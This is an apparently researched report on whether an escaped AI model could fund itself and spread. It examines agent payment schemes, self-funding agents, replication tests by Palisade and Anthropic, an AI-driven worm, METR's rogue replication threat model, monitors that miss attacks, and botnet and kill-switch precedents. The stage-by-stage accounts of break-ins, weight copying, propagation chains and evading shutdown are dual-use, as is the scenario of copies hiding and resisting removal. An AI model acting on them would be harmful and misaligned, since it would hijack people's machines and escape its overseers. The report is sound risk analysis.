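OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in early December that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment method the company launched for Dots in November, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. At first, only American subscribers to the more expensive ChatGPT Pro plan could use it.

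OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet gives an agent a token in place of the card number, so the agent can pay without seeing the card details. The user has to pass a check such as Face ID for every purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The user also reviews the items, sees the total and selects the card (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The card's issuer and OpenAI both know who the customer is. A model that had copied itself out would have no subscriber to approve a payment.

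OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For example, a user might approve a monthly budget in advance instead of approving each purchase. An agent with that permission could pay a server bill for months without asking again, although the charges would still appear on the user's statement.

Some people are already comfortable delegating whole transactions to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. The buyers and sellers all worked for the same company, though, so they had more reason to trust each other than strangers would.

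Agents also need sellers who will accept their business. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents. Others block them by accident, and OpenAI says that merchants' risk systems will have to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. At present, even an agent buying for a named and willing customer cannot shop everywhere.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, also covers purchases made while the user is away. The user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price. Merchants and payment companies can check the mandate, which also serves as evidence if someone disputes the purchase. AP2 works with several payment methods, including cards and stablecoins, and does not replace their own checks.

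Visa and Mastercard announced similar schemes, Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token that an agent can use, and the cardholder can limit what the agent spends. The card's issuer still knows who the cardholder is and can refuse a payment.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase took another approach with x402, a payment protocol it released in May 2025 and named after 402, the web status code for "payment required". When software requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price. The software then sends a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and receives the service. x402 does not itself check who owns the paying wallet or whether a person authorised the purchase, but the seller can still ask the buyer for identification, and the stablecoin's issuer can freeze the coins.

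x402 solves the practical problem of how software can make a payment, but the wallet must have money in it. For a copied-out model, that money would have to come from earnings, theft or a human backer.

### Agents that are meant to pay for themselves

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, open-source software for agents that are supposed to earn enough to cover their own computing costs. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and stops running when its money is gone. But a person installs the software, writes the agent's initial instructions and provides its first funds. The agent is normally a harness that calls a hosted model, so no frontier model's weights leave the model's developer. Automaton makes it easier for an agent to spend what it earns, but finding customers is a much harder problem.

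Andon Labs has begun to offer other people Pion, the platform behind its own businesses. Slashdot describes it as a research preview with a waiting list, where people can hand a business over to agents that have access to email, phone, banking, a web browser and secure computers. Here too, someone owns the business and its bank account before the agent takes over.

This initial help matters because a copy has to pay for a server before doing any work on it. Forty H200s cost about $6,300 a day, and freelance clients often pay only after they have received the work. At Andon Market, the founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, the remaining $60,000 would last about seven more months. A copied-out model that lost money at the same rate and had no starting capital could not have paid its first bill.

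## Tests in which agents used other people's machines

A model that ran on other people's machines without their permission would not need money for hosting, because the owners would be paying the bills. It would not need an account either, because the owners would already have opened one or bought the hardware. At the prices given earlier, this would save about $730 to $1,460 a month for a small copy on one A100, and about $190,000 a month for a copy of the hypothetical frontier model.

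In exchange, the model would need to find a machine that it could break into over a network and that had enough memory for its weights. It would then have to get inference software working on hardware that nobody had prepared for it. It would also be committing a crime from the start, whereas a paying customer may give nobody a reason to investigate.

The machines best suited to running a model are probably also the ones their owners watch most closely. A company that pays several dollars an hour for GPUs will want to know why they have slowed down. The owner of an old TV box may not check it for years, but the box can barely run a model. In 2026, researchers tested agents on GPU servers, on a mixed network like a company's, and on cheap household devices.

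### Palisade's test on deliberately weak servers

In the Palisade test already described, Air and colleagues asked each agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%).

These rates exclude refusals. Counting every run, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 27%, and GPT-5.4 only 15%, because it refused 46 of 82 times. The rates without refusals are the right ones for judging ability, but the rates for all runs are closer to how often these models would have succeeded if someone had simply given them the task.

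Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, so the 81% does not measure how likely Claude is to copy itself. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate an upper bound on how well open-weight models will do as they approach the current frontier. Qwen3.6-27B did copy its own weights, so its 33% is a better measure of self-replication, though for a much smaller model.

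The servers were easy targets. According to Air and colleagues, the servers had none of the defensive layers of real deployments, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. Each application also stored login details for its server, which real web applications rarely expose in this way. An intruder would typically need several more steps to get from a real application to the operating system.

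The researchers also gave every agent the name and address of its target. On the real internet, an agent would first have to find a server that had suitable GPUs and that it could break into. Air and colleagues did not test this step, which they think is likely the main bottleneck. An agent that succeeds 81% of the time when given the address of a weak server might still spend weeks looking for one.

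### Multiplying the stages

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, which shows where the agents failed. The table covers the runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in which one agent had to break in and a second had to copy the model. The second agent started with only the login details and an instruction to replicate.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
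| Accepted the task | 47 | |
| Found the web application | 45 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 76% |
| Logged in to the server | 31 | 91% |
| Gained full control | 30 | 97% |
| Started the second agent | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model files | 12 | 80% |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 75% |
| Started the inference server | 9 | 100% |
| Received an answer from the copy | 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the shares gives the overall success rate:

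0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.19

This is the same as 9 ÷ 47, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Each share is calculated only from runs that passed the previous stage, so the calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Multiplying the results of nine separate tests, one for each stage, would give the right answer only if success at one stage were unrelated to success at the next.

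A more reliable handover to the second agent would help most. The agent gained full control in 64% of runs, but half of those runs ended before the second agent started. If the handover had always worked and later stages had succeeded at the same rates, the overall success rate would have doubled to 38%. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses without optimising them, so it seems that better software could reduce this problem without a better model.

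Other models failed at other steps. Qwen3.6-27B gained control of the server in 58% of runs and copied the weights in all but one of those. It got the inference server running in only 16 of the remaining 27. Claude Opus 4.5 broke in and found the files every time, but only 6 of the 26 inference servers it started answered a request. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 got an answer from 29 of 34. Since Opus 4.5 could already break in reliably, the rise in overall success from 16% to 81% came mainly from getting a model to work on the compromised server.

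### Why ten tries would not give 88%

An agent that fails can try again. If Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had ten independent tries, each with a 19% chance, its chance of succeeding at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 9/47)¹⁰ ≈ 88%

With only 47 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The chance of at least one success in ten tries would then be between about 65% and 98%.

The bigger problem is that real tries are not independent. Air and colleagues report that late failures typically happened because the agent's context window overflowed or a transfer timed out. A slow connection will probably still be slow on the next try. An agent that lacks the knowledge to get into a particular server may fail on the next nine tries too, and the owner might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness.

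Suppose the agent has a 38% chance per try against half of all servers and no chance against the other half. Its average success rate is still 19%, but ten tries at a randomly chosen server would get it in only about 50% of the time. If it could always break into 19% of servers and never into the rest, ten tries at the same server would be no better than one.

Trying ten different servers gets closer to the 88% chance of success, because a defence that stops the agent at one may be absent at another. But many servers run the same software and receive the same updates, and the agent has the same gaps in its knowledge each time. If refusals are included, the success rate falls to 7% and the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries falls to 53%. Refusals can be correlated too, though, because a model that refuses a particular request once is likely to refuse it again.

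An agent that learns from its mistakes can also do better on later tries. In Anthropic's tests, described below, small models that could read notes left by earlier copies became much more successful at one part of the task.

### Chains of copies

A copy that answers requests may still be unable to spread, which requires breaking into another machine and setting up a further copy there. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a server after a successful run and starting an attack from it on a server with a different weakness. Excluding refusals again, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second step and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third.

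With one try at each step, the chance of completing all three would be about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), excluding refusals. If refusals count as failures at every step, the chance falls to about one in 11,000. The model refused 327 of 421 times at the third step. An instruction to replicate doesn't pass reliably from copy to copy if each new copy can refuse it.

A stronger demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Given a single prompt, the agent on the first machine broke into the second, installed a copy of itself and started it, and that copy did the same to the third. The last copy was running on the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The prompt contained no attack code and no information about later targets. But no copy had to search for a target, because the researchers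 had configured each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one.

The researchers ended the experiment there, although the final copy could have continued. The full cycle can therefore work over long distances without help, but a single chain doesn't show how often such chains would succeed. If Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate applied to every step, a chain of three steps would succeed about 4% of the time.

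The number of copies would grow only if each made, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removed it. At a 19% success rate, a copy would need just over five tries, on average, to make a new one. That isn't many for software that works around the clock, provided it keeps finding suitable machines.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A month after Palisade's study, a team led from the University of Toronto reported what happens when many copies try to spread at once (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, for example, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 but could not infect machines already patched against the flaw it used. The Toronto-led team's worm instead uses a language model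 to work out a separate attack for each machine.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household-type devices. They had given each machine a weakness of a kind common on real company networks. In 15 separate seven-day runs, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

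The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. This matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified. Dividing by the 33 machines instead would give 70%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

This test bears more directly on the hardware question than Palisade's because most of the infected machines didn't need a GPU. The worm's open-weight model fits on a single GPU. When the worm captured a machine with one, it installed a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their requests to it. These weaker copies resemble the harness-only agents described earlier, except that they depend on another stolen machine rather than a company that can close an account.

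Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, since the victims supply the computing power. A model that copied itself out this way would have no monthly bill for computing, but it would depend on machines that could disappear without notice. Losing a GPU machine would cut off every copy that relied on it, unless those copies could reach another.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, puts the worm's success rate for a full attack at about 37%, and adds that the number of copies makes up for the fragility of individual attempts. This explains how the worm could take over most of the network even though most of its attacks failed. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, five attempts per machine would have captured 90% of the network. Dozens of copies made attempts over a week and still missed more than a third of it, which suggests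 that the attempts were not independent and some machines were harder for this model.

In three cases, the worm used published security notices to exploit weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. A model with old knowledge can therefore keep finding ways in, which puts organisations that take months to install updates at a disadvantage. Some traditional attacks already benefit from the same delay. WannaCry, for example, exploited a flaw for which a fix had been available for months.

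The researchers did a lot of the work in advance. Single-GPU models tend to lose track of long tasks and lack specialised knowledge, so the researchers built an elaborate harness to compensate. Their results support the view that ability depends on the harness as well as the weights, but don't show that a model could have built such a harness itself. A copied-out model might bring one with it, or write one if it were good enough at programming.

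Guan and colleagues also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, and did not design or instruct it to cover its tracks. This was responsible, but it means the test provides little evidence about how long such a program would last on a network whose owners were looking for it. The researchers have withheld the worm's code, and the University of Toronto is setting up a process to vet people who want access to it for defensive research.

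### Fifteen TV boxes and eight simulated devices

Most devices connected to the internet have no GPU suitable for a language model, which limits the number of targets in both tests. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether much cheaper devices would be enough. They reported several experiments, each covering a different part of the problem.

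In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to install and run another model on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the other model was Llama 3.1-8B, and the hardware included a Mac, a gaming GPU and a small computer for hobbyists (*Claude团队又搞事*, 2026). This is a real skill, since setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine often frustrates human programmers. But the agent didn't have to break into the machines, which might have been the hardest part.

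Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a model. The researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, so a thousand-word answer would take nearly an hour.

The researchers divided up the model themselves. All 15 boxes had to be working at the same time. If each box were independently online 95% of the time, all 15 would be online together only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so a practical version would need spare boxes.

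The third experiment combined the steps. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other devices, copy the worm to them and get a model working on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model the researchers tested completed the cycle.

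With only five trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Zhou and Freeman themselves regard the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the simulated devices required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes simplified tests with some security steps removed.

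GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, either. It ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, and it installed a model with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻. A smaller model may not be able to do what GLM-5.2 did, so the copies could not have continued without the server. In Palisade's runs with Claude and GPT, a capable model also installed a weaker one.

Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan reports that when copies left notes for later ones, small models' success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. The notes, kept in a text file passed from copy to copy, let later generations avoid earlier mistakes.

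### How much computing power is in two million TV boxes

Criminals have already assembled networks of such devices. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines, largely cheap TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. Two million boxes, divided into groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but their combined output would only equal that of about forty H100 GPUs, by Anthropic's estimate.

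Renting forty H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each costs about $110 an hour, so hijacking two million devices would be an extremely laborious way to get fairly little computing power. The advantage for a copied-out model would be that hijacked devices require no account and have no single owner who could switch them all off.

A group of TV boxes would also work very slowly. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports that Gemma running on them would need an estimated 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new hardware, and Qwen3.5-9B about 28 to 51 hours (*AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家*, 2026). At 0.39 tokens per second, Gemma's range equals roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work.

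If each group of 15 boxes set up one more group every 71 to 150 hours, one group would grow to two million boxes in 17 doublings, or 7 to 15 weeks. This assumes that every box was equally easy to take over and that nobody removed any. Zhou and Freeman also expect a doubling time of days. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy on GPU servers, so spreading through cheap devices would be much slower, but far more of them are available.

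A frontier model would be impractical on this hardware. Five terabytes of weights would fill the entire memory of 1,250 TV boxes, and each token would have to pass through all of them. The boxes are therefore relevant mainly as possible hosts for small open-weight models.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models (30 billion parameters or fewer) to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after.

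The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to 虎嗅网, the researchers fitted a line to the scores of small open-weight models and found an increase of about 13.7 points a year. The line fits well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They took GLM-5.2's score as the threshold and calculated when the line would reach it.

A close fit to past scores doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, but the forecast depends on it continuing for only a few months. The score needed to complete the cycle is less certain. If it is three points above GLM-5.2's score, the forecast date is about 80 days later, and if it is three points below, about 80 days earlier. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test that succeeded, so the score needed could be lower than its own.

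The index also measures general ability. A small model might match GLM-5.2's score by doing well on short questions but still lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps, as small models did in Anthropic's own tests. Better harnesses could let a small model do better than its score suggests, as Guan and colleagues found. According to the Dispute Index, Zhou and Freeman call the date a rough estimate. It seems best to read it as a forecast that small models will soon pass this simplified test. Passing it would not mean that they could spread across real devices, many of which do require a login.

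### Instructed agents and unprotected targets

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's interpretation the next day. According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't support its headline. In his view, it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

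According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, instead took the research as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the agents were following instructions, so none of these experiments is evidence that a model would spread on its own initiative. But an agent that can set up a working copy when instructed has the skill to do it, and someone who wanted to cause harm could give the same instruction.

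His objection to the use of open devices is stronger. If breaking in is the hardest step, an experiment that omits it can't show how often the whole sequence would work. Zhou and Freeman don't dispute this, since they describe their result as an upper bound. They could reasonably reply that insecure devices are common and that other studies have tested break-ins, but the case would then depend on combining results from experiments with different models and targets.

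The table compares what the agents did for themselves in each of the main tests.

| | Palisade, May | Toronto-led, June | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found its own targets | No, the prompt named them | Yes, within the test network | Yes, among eight devices |
| Broke in | Yes, through one planted weakness | Yes, through planted weaknesses | No login to get past |
| Copied the model that directed the attack | Qwen did, Claude and GPT did not | Yes, onto machines with a GPU | No, it installed a smaller model |
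| Copies could spread further without outside hardware | Yes, in the runs with Qwen | Yes | No, the directing model stayed on a separate server |

Kurtzer's complaint that nothing replicated itself applies well to Anthropic's experiment with GLM-5.2, but not to the chain across four machines, in which Qwen3.6-27B broke into each server, copied its own weights and launched a copy that did the same. The Toronto-led worm also carried its own model and had to find its way around the network. Together, the tests leave little doubt that an agent running on an open-weight model can complete the cycle of breaking in, copying itself and launching the copy if it can reach suitable machines with known kinds of weakness.

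Outside experts who commented on Palisade's study accepted this but thought it more familiar than it sounded. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached", according to Live Science. Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence considered the agent's steps fairly standard for an intrusion and was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up existing attacks. A person who deploys such an agent can choose the targets, supply the harness and pay for the first machine, so a model should succeed with that help before it can succeed alone.

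Anthropic said in October that it had not yet seen a replicator entirely out of control, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026).

### Why none of this was a test of a frontier-sized copy

The largest model an agent copied in Palisade's tests has 122 billion parameters and runs on two GPUs. The Toronto-led worm's model needs one GPU, and Anthropic's TV boxes ran a model with 26 billion parameters. The hypothetical frontier model would need five connected servers with forty H200 GPUs in total, and it couldn't produce any output if it lost control of even one server.

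An agent with Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% per server would take over all five about 34% of the time if the attempts were independent. This is a poor estimate because connected servers usually have the same owner and administrators. One set of stolen credentials might open all of them, and one alert could lead the owner to shut them all down. Such clusters also tend to be busy and expensive, so their owners would probably notice if somebody else's model took up all the memory.

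Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, even for the models they tested. They expect that fraction to grow as companies install more GPUs, and they expect capable models to get smaller. Small open-weight models would benefit first from both trends. For now, a frontier model could use far more of other people's machines by installing a smaller model than by copying itself.

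## Staying online and being shut down

A copy that had got onto a suitable machine would have to stay there or keep finding others. If it were renting, it would first have to keep paying the bill. The five servers in the frontier-sized example cost about $6,300 a day, and a host that stops being paid will suspend the account and eventually delete its data.

### What continued hosting takes

Hardware can fail even if the customer pays on time. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. At that rate, a cluster of forty GPUs would have one about every 53 days. The host normally repairs its own machines, but the customer has to notice the fault, move to another server if necessary and reload the weights. A model that has stopped running can't do any of this, so something else would have to restart it. Keeping one spare server ready for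 the frontier-sized copy would add about $38,000 a month.

An AI model running on hijacked machines would lose some of them over time, because nobody would maintain them for the model. Owners reinstall software, replace old equipment and sometimes notice the intrusion. A network that lost 5% of its machines each week and replaced none would shrink to about half its size in three months.

Hosts also receive complaints about their customers, for example when a server sends spam or attacks other machines. They usually forward the complaint to the customer and expect an answer. Writing a plausible reply is probably one of the easier tasks for a language model. But if the complaints continue, the host will want the problem fixed, not just explained, and it may ask for proof of identity that it didn't require at sign-up.

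### Who could end it

Several organisations could take a copy offline, and each would notice different things.

| Who | What they might notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Unpaid bills, complaints, odd use of GPUs or the network | Suspend the account, switch off the servers, preserve data for investigators |
| Payment firm | Disputed charges, links to reported fraud | Refuse payments, freeze money, close the account |
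| Network operator | Attacks or unusual traffic from an address | Block the traffic, disconnect the customer |
| Police | Victims' reports, records from the companies above | Obtain court orders, seize servers and domains, arrest human accomplices |
| Developer | Signs that someone copied the weights, reports of familiar behaviour | Warn the others, help them recognise the model, cut off access to its hosted models |

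The host can shut a copy down fastest, but it may have little reason to. A copy that paid its bills and did freelance work would look much like a small AI company. It would probably keep its hosting longer than one that relied on fraud, whose victims could report it.

The developer has the most control before the weights leave its systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any agent that sets off an automated monitor unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

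Monitors still miss some attacks, though. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time but never caught 20 of them, so more runs would probably not have helped with those 20.

The office of US Rep. Ted Lieu complains in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI could end those runs once it noticed, but it would not be able to shut down a copy running on somebody else's machine.

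Some "kill switches" now on sale or under discussion would work only in particular cases. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that blocks the credentials an agent uses. This could stop an agent that had copied only its harness and still depended on its old accounts, but not a copy with its own weights, machine and accounts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid licence to operate. A chip without one could stop working no matter who controlled the server. But according to Axios, the technology would have to withstand sophisticated attacks, and countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate. The millions of chips already in use would presumably not be covered.

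### METR's case that copies could multiply

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR considered what would happen if copies multiplied faster than anyone removed them. Their report relies on a series of premises.

The scenario begins with capable agents that no human oversees, either because somebody stole or released the model or because it got out by itself. The agents then find an income, and METR thought that even a small share of existing fraud would bring in a lot of money. They use the money to get computing power despite having no legal identity, and they multiply while the authorities try to shut them down. Finally, the population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

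METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. It accepted that the authorities could close a big data centre once they identified it, so it considered AI copies spread across many small, hidden clusters. After speaking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden, which would make it impractical to shut them all down.

"No decisive barrier" is a fairly weak claim. A fraud check that stops nine attempts out of ten is not decisive, because the tenth attempt succeeds. But several such barriers in a row could stop most escaped models early on, when there are few copies and little money. Agents have also lost money running shops and cafés, which makes METR's premise about income look harder to satisfy, although those businesses were legal and METR had crime in mind.

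METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than some others and was unsure whether developers needed to plan for it separately. A model with all these skills would also be useful to criminals and hostile governments, and might speed up AI research inside the company that built it. Those dangers don't depend on copies surviving on their own, and they might arise sooner.

### Stopping growth and finding the last copy

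Earlier that year, in May, Segerie (2024) wrote in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the AI safety field was neglecting the threat, and called for a non-proliferation treaty. He put the probability of a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60% if agents became able to adapt fully, which for him included hiding and resisting shutdown. He thought even shutting down the internet, at enormous cost, would not be enough, because a single surviving copy could spread again.

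One critic replied that the threat was overrated for models of roughly human ability. The critic argued that such agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. Their crimes might be hard to prevent, but stopping them from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive law enforcement, and they would become easier to detect the more work they did.

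Others in the discussion doubted that governments could control purchases and rentals so easily. Many people and organizations around the world already have suitable GPUs, and some countries might keep their rules loose even if others tightened theirs. Even governments with a lot of resources have found it hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely. But these participants did not expect escaped agents to obtain a large share of the world's GPUs. Both sides agreed that the authorities could limit the scale of the problem, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone could end it.

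A simple calculation shows why both sides could be right. Suppose there are 100 separate copies and the authorities have an independent 99% chance of finding each one. On average, they would remove 99% of the copies. The chance that they would find all 100 is only about 37%:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Defenders wouldn't have to find every copy at once, however. If each copy made fewer than one new copy on average before somebody removed it, the population would shrink and eventually die out, just as an epidemic ends when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Defenders could achieve this by removing copies sooner or making new machines harder to obtain, but they would have to keep up the effort because a copy that sat unused on a disk could start the process again.

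The same reasoning suggests that the first few copies matter most. Suppose each copy makes a random number of new ones, averaging 1.5 (a Poisson distribution). A population that starts from one copy would die out about 42% of the time, because the first copies might by chance make too few new ones. A population that starts from ten independent copies would die out about once in 6,300 cases. Ten real copies would be more likely to die out than this because they would share weaknesses, but early detection would still make a large difference.

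Air and colleagues side with the pessimists about shutting down a population of copies that has already spread, for which they see "no single off switch". They note, however, that an agent acting on its own initiative would face more barriers than one that a person deploys. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that shutdown would be difficult because no organisation has authority over all the systems the copies might be running on.

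*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. This seems too strong. Switching off a server always stops the copy on it, and doing so often enough could keep the average number of new copies each copy makes below one. But it would be hard to verify that all copies of a model were gone, which *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes as an unsolved problem. That paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

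### What happened to botnets

Botnets, or networks of hijacked machines, are the closest real precedent. Police and technology companies have been trying to shut them down for more than two decades.

IPIDEA's recovery from a disruption supports the pessimists' view. IPIDEA was one of the largest "residential proxy" networks, which pass customers' internet traffic through household devices. A coordinated operation disrupted it in January 2026, but CyberScoop reports that it was back to nearly half its strength within hours and later exceeded its original size, with about 10 million internet addresses. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs, a security research team, said he had seen all botnets rebuild, but none so fast.

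Emotet, a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware, took longer to return. Police shut down its infrastructure in January 2021, and it came back that November, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. Black Lotus Labs found about 200 of its control servers in roughly the four months after its return, compared with more than 300 in May 2019 alone.

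Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, also returned, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. Microsoft and law enforcement agencies had announced in May 2025 that they had taken down or blocked 2,300 of its domains and seized its control panel.

The Sality botnet infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years before it was dismantled, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). It began as a virus in 2003 and had no central server for the police to seize, because infected machines passed instructions directly to one another. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and its partners exploited this design by putting false entries into the machines' contact lists, which cut them off from one another and from the operator. CrowdStrike considers the network irrecoverable.

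By then, Sality had shrunk to a little over 15,000 connected machines, about 0.14% of all it had ever infected. Its operator is still at large and could try to build a replacement, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026). CrowdStrike estimates that the main program Sality distributed over its last eight years or so stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency. That averages about $1,600 a month, slightly more than the highest estimate for renting a single A100. Other programs may have brought in more money, but a botnet can evidently survive for decades without making much money or becoming powerful.

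Defenders can sometimes pressure suppliers instead of going after individual machines. In November 2026, Google and its partners took down the XCPE botnet, which they attributed to the Chinese device maker Videostrong, and Google banned the company (Muncaster, 2026, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*).

Even so, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks online threats, counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026. This was 30% fewer than in the previous six months, but still almost 2,500 a month.

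These cases make recovery look easier than it would be for a copied-out model. The people who run a botnet don't depend on the infected machines to keep working, so they can rebuild it after a takedown. A model would need at least one working copy, or a human helper, to do the rebuilding. A proxy network can also use almost any household device, whereas a frontier-sized copy would need five connected GPU servers, and far fewer of those are available as replacements.

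On the other hand, most botnets depend on a few human operators, who need sleep and can go to prison. If every surviving copy of a model could write software and look for new machines, each could do the operators' job. The history of botnets is good evidence that removing infrastructure often fails to end an operation, but it doesn't establish how well a model would recover without people.

### RAND's options for an emergency

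If investigators knew where a copy was running, they could ask the host to switch it off or cut the power to the building. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) deliberately leaves out such local measures. It considers an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

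The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth and damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to expose the whole contiguous United States to a strong pulse. The effect on computers would be very uncertain, since a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field about tenfold. The pulse might wreck the power grid but leave many data centres undamaged. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

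A global internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that route traffic and translate website names into addresses, or disconnecting major physical hubs. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers for website names have their headquarters in the United States, so he thinks interfering with the name system may be easier. But other computers keep copies of the root records, and an AI might not need website names. Disconnecting the physical network would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

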